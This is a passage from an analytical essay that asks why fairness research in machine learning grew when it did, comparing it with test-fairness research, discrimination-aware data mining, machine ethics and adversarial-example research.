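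Conflicting definitions of fairness therefore preceded a halt in research on test fairness and rapid growth in research on machine learning fairness. Easier access to data may partly explain the difference. A researcher in 2018 could download the COMPAS data and measure how badly two definitions conflicted, while Cleary had needed class photographs to find out which students were black. But Hutchinson and Mitchell do not propose this explanation, and large testing organisations must have had far more data than one researcher could collect.

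A lack of law is a poor explanation for the halt, because legal pressure on employers was still growing. The four-fifths rule came two years after the special issue.

The ideas also stayed influential after the research on definitions had faded. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman introduced what became *differential item functioning*, a check on individual test questions. A question passes if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. Test designers still use such checks. In 1981 the US Employment Service began applying group-based fairness to job seekers by ranking each applicant only against members of the same ethnic group. This practice, called *race-norming*, continued until Congress banned it in 1991.

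### Discrimination-aware data mining

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) brought the problem of discrimination to computer scientists who search large sets of records for patterns, in *Discrimination-aware data mining*. Their longer version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, explains the method with a made-up example. A lender puts 25% of applicants from New York in its bad credit class, but 75% of black applicants from the city. The second figure is three times the first, so an auditor whose limit was three would report discrimination.

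The method can also work when the lender's records omit race. Suppose the lender puts 95% of the applicants from one neighbourhood in the bad class, and census data show that 80% of its residents are black. If the applicants resemble the residents, 80 of every 100 applicants are black. Only five of the 100 avoid the bad class, so at least 75 of the 80 black applicants are in it. That is about 94%, more than 3.7 times the citywide rate.

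Other researchers worked on preventing discrimination. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measured discrimination by the difference in selection rates. In their example, an employer accepts four of five men and two of five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. One of their remedies, *reweighing*, changes how much each record counts during training. Each accepted man gets a weight of 0.75, each rejected man 2, each accepted woman 1.5 and each rejected woman two-thirds. The weighted acceptance rate is then 3/5 for both sexes, and an ordinary learning algorithm can train on the weighted records.

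These researchers could cite many laws. Ruggieri and his co-authors listed American statutes on credit, housing and employment. Kamiran and Calders added Australian and European law, including a March 2011 European court ruling that insurers would soon have to stop charging women less than men. In 2010 Calders and Sicco Verwer wrote that careless use of machine learning would lead to "huge fines for companies", in an abstract reproduced in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020).

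The computer scientists lacked a famous case in which software had discriminated. Kamiran and Calders motivated their work with three scenarios, one of them about an unnamed employment bureau whose records favour white men for senior posts. Economists and sociologists had documented discrimination by human lenders and employers, so the computer scientists could cite a social problem, but they had no product to investigate.

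The fairness field stayed small through 2016, with no more than seven papers a year in the count by Hort and colleagues. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017), by Žliobaitė, who worked in the field, is mostly a grant proposal that she wrote in the summer of 2015 and updated a year later. She described the field as still emerging, even though it had dozens of measures and several major newspapers had published articles on biased algorithms. The European Research Council interviewed her but did not fund the project, which is weak evidence about the field because most such proposals fail. When she released the text in August 2017, she noted that many papers had come out in the past year and that the field was advancing very rapidly.

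Data mining researchers in 2010 and fairness researchers in 2018 had the same most popular metric, the same German Credit dataset and much of the same law, so none of these can explain by itself why the field took off when it did. This comparison separates the causes better than comparing fairness research with machine ethics does, but it leaves several possible causes from 2014 to 2016: the FAT/ML workshop, the White House report, the COMPAS story and the definitions by Hardt and colleagues.

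Shifts in topic within the field partly support the COMPAS story. Lenders and Oloo found that papers on criminal risk assessment increased after 2016, and papers on hiring increased after a 2018 report that Amazon had scrapped a recruitment tool that favoured men. All these researchers shared the same conferences and definitions, so public scandals probably affected what they studied. It is harder to tell whether the scandals brought in new researchers or redirected existing ones.

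### Growth without much law or harm

Research on adversarial examples took nearly the opposite path from research on fair tests. In a well-known early case, researchers changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that a person would notice nothing, yet an image classifier labelled it an ostrich. The attacker's task is short enough to write as a formula:

find δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

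Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the change, which the limit ε keeps small. A researcher who proposes a defence can report the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. She needs only a trained network and a public set of images, and the next researcher can try to break her defence.

Lorenz (2024) starts his timeline of attack methods in 2014. Carlini (2018), a security researcher, kept a list of papers on the subject that had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019. It had 13,697 when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's continuation added 2,806 papers in the following year, but it selects them with a classifier and may include papers that Carlini would have left out. These totals are not comparable with the counts of fairness research, for which people screened the papers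 by hand, but the growth was clearly rapid.

No law comparable to Title VII required companies to test image classifiers for adversarial examples, and there was little documented public harm. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies an attack in the name of security should describe at least one realistic situation where it matters, and calls even a rough analysis "the bare minimum". This suggests that many papers had not described such a situation. Some harm may still have gone undocumented, because victims of a successful attack might not report it.

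The field also grew without a large conference of its own, since researchers could publish at the main machine learning conferences. Fairness researchers who developed methods also published there. In the survey by Hort and colleagues, 38 of the 341 papers appeared at NeurIPS and 27 at ICML, another leading machine learning conference, compared with 13 at FAccT.

### The boom in machine learning

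Perhaps none of the specific causes mattered much, and fairness research grew because machine learning did. In 2012 a neural network won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, and students, companies and money poured into machine learning. Subfields tend to grow when their parent field does.

The boom in machine learning probably accounts for only part of the early growth in fairness research. NeurIPS accepted roughly 570 papers in 2016 and just over 1,000 in 2018, an increase of about 80%. Hort and colleagues' count allows for at most seven papers on bias mitigation in 2016. Growth at the same rate would have produced at most about 13 in 2018, but they found 46. These counts are small and one conference is a rough measure of a whole field, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The later growth is easier to attribute to the boom, because responsible AI's share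 of papers at the main conferences has been steady since 2019.

Research on adversarial examples and research on fairness both grew during the machine learning boom, but fairness took off about three years after adversarial examples. Machine ethicists were also working in those years, but mostly with methods that newcomers from machine learning did not know. A boom seems to help a subfield most when the subfield can use the skills of the people the boom attracts.

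The boom could also have helped fairness research grow indirectly, by creating more systems that could do harm. According to *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, machine learning had moved from placing advertisements and filtering spam to screening loan applicants, deploying police and informing bail decisions. This probably made fairness research seem more urgent. But COMPAS, the most famous case, hardly depended on the boom, since it dates from the late 1990s.

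Language models offer a second boom to compare. *Whose fairness?* (2026) sorts 692 papers on AI bias by topic and finds that general methods and language models drove a surge after 2022, while output on health care stayed steady, so the boom did not increase work on every topic equally. Papers on language models, 22% of the total, fit the idea that researchers follow the dominant technique. So does the growth of moral evaluation once language models became widely available. The increase in general methods is less clear evidence, because much of that work does not need a language model.

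### The cases side by side

The table lists what each field had in the years shown. "Fit" means researchers could use their parent field's dominant technique, and "paying demand" means companies, governments or other institutions had a reason to pay for results.

| | Fair tests, 1966–76 | Data mining, 2008–14 | Machine ethics, 2004–18 | Fairness research, from 2017 | Adversarial examples, from 2014 |
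|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared metrics | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visible harm | Yes | Little from software | Little that moral reasoning would have prevented | Yes | Little |
| Law | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | Little |
| Own conference | No, but a leading journal | No, but leading conferences | Small meetings until 2018 | From 2018 | No, but leading conferences |
| Fit | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
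| Paying demand | Yes | Little | Some, mainly military | Yes | Some |
| Boom in parent field | Probably not | Only at the end | Yes, but little used | Yes | Yes |
| Growth | A burst, then a halt | Slow | Slow | Rapid | Rapid |

Fair tests and fairness research both had metrics, harm, law, fit and paying demand, but only fairness research is still growing. So these five causes together do not guarantee lasting growth. The clearest remaining differences in the table are the conference and the boom. Easily shared data may be another difference, though the table does not include it.

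Research on adversarial examples grew rapidly with little relevant law, little documented harm and no conference of its own, so a field doesn't need any of the three to become large. They may still have mattered for fairness research, which grew by a different route. Few people would have cared about a gap between two groups' error rates if nobody thought the gap was unjust or illegal.

Comparing machine ethics with research on adversarial examples comes closest to Mill's method of difference. Between 2014 and 2018, both fields had little legal support and little documented harm to motivate them, and both could have benefited from the boom. They differed mainly in whether they had a metric and how well their methods fit those in fashion. A shortage of scandals or laws is therefore a weaker explanation for the slow growth of machine ethics, but the comparison cannot show whether the missing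 metric or the unfashionable methods slowed it more.

A field that had either a good fit with machine learning research or an agreed metric, but not both, would help separate these two causes. Research on explaining the decisions of machine learning models may be an example, since it grew quickly after about 2016 without an agreed measure of a good explanation. That would suggest that fit matters more than a metric. But by then European data protection law and company customers were also creating demand for explanations, which may account for some of the growth.

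All these comparisons concern size, and they would come out differently for influence. Research on fair tests continued to affect how institutions scored people after work on its definitions had stopped, because law and the institutions that used tests kept the ideas in practice. There is no similar record here for adversarial examples, so the table cannot show how far a field gains influence without law.

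### Where the coding is open to dispute

Several entries in the table depend on what one counts as part of a field. Work on fair tests "faded" only if one counts just the work on general definitions of fairness. If research on individual test questions also counts, one could say that the field changed its subject and carried on. Hutchinson and Mitchell give no yearly totals, and they rely partly on Cole's recollections.

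Discrimination-aware data mining is arguably an early part of fairness research. Hort and colleagues count both in one series, and Calders and Verwer's paper won an award in 2020 for being "ahead of the current trend". Comparing the two therefore means comparing earlier and later years of the same work, and anything else that changed in between could explain the difference. The date of the change is also uncertain. Hort and colleagues found the largest jump in 2018. *Exposing Algorithmic Discrimination and Its Consequences in Modern Society* (2023), which covers 97 papers reporting cases of discrimination, also puts the turning point in 2018 but finds a gradual rise from 2013. If growth began in 2013, the 2016 COMPAS story cannot have started it.

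The entries for harm are also debatable, since Whiteacre's and Sweeney's studies came out before the field grew. Calling harm "little" in those years is partly a judgment about how many people noticed it.

The outcomes also cover different periods. Research on fair tests surged for about ten years, and research on fairness in machine learning has been growing quickly for about as long. In March 1976, when research on fair tests had a special issue of a leading journal, it would have been counted as a success too.
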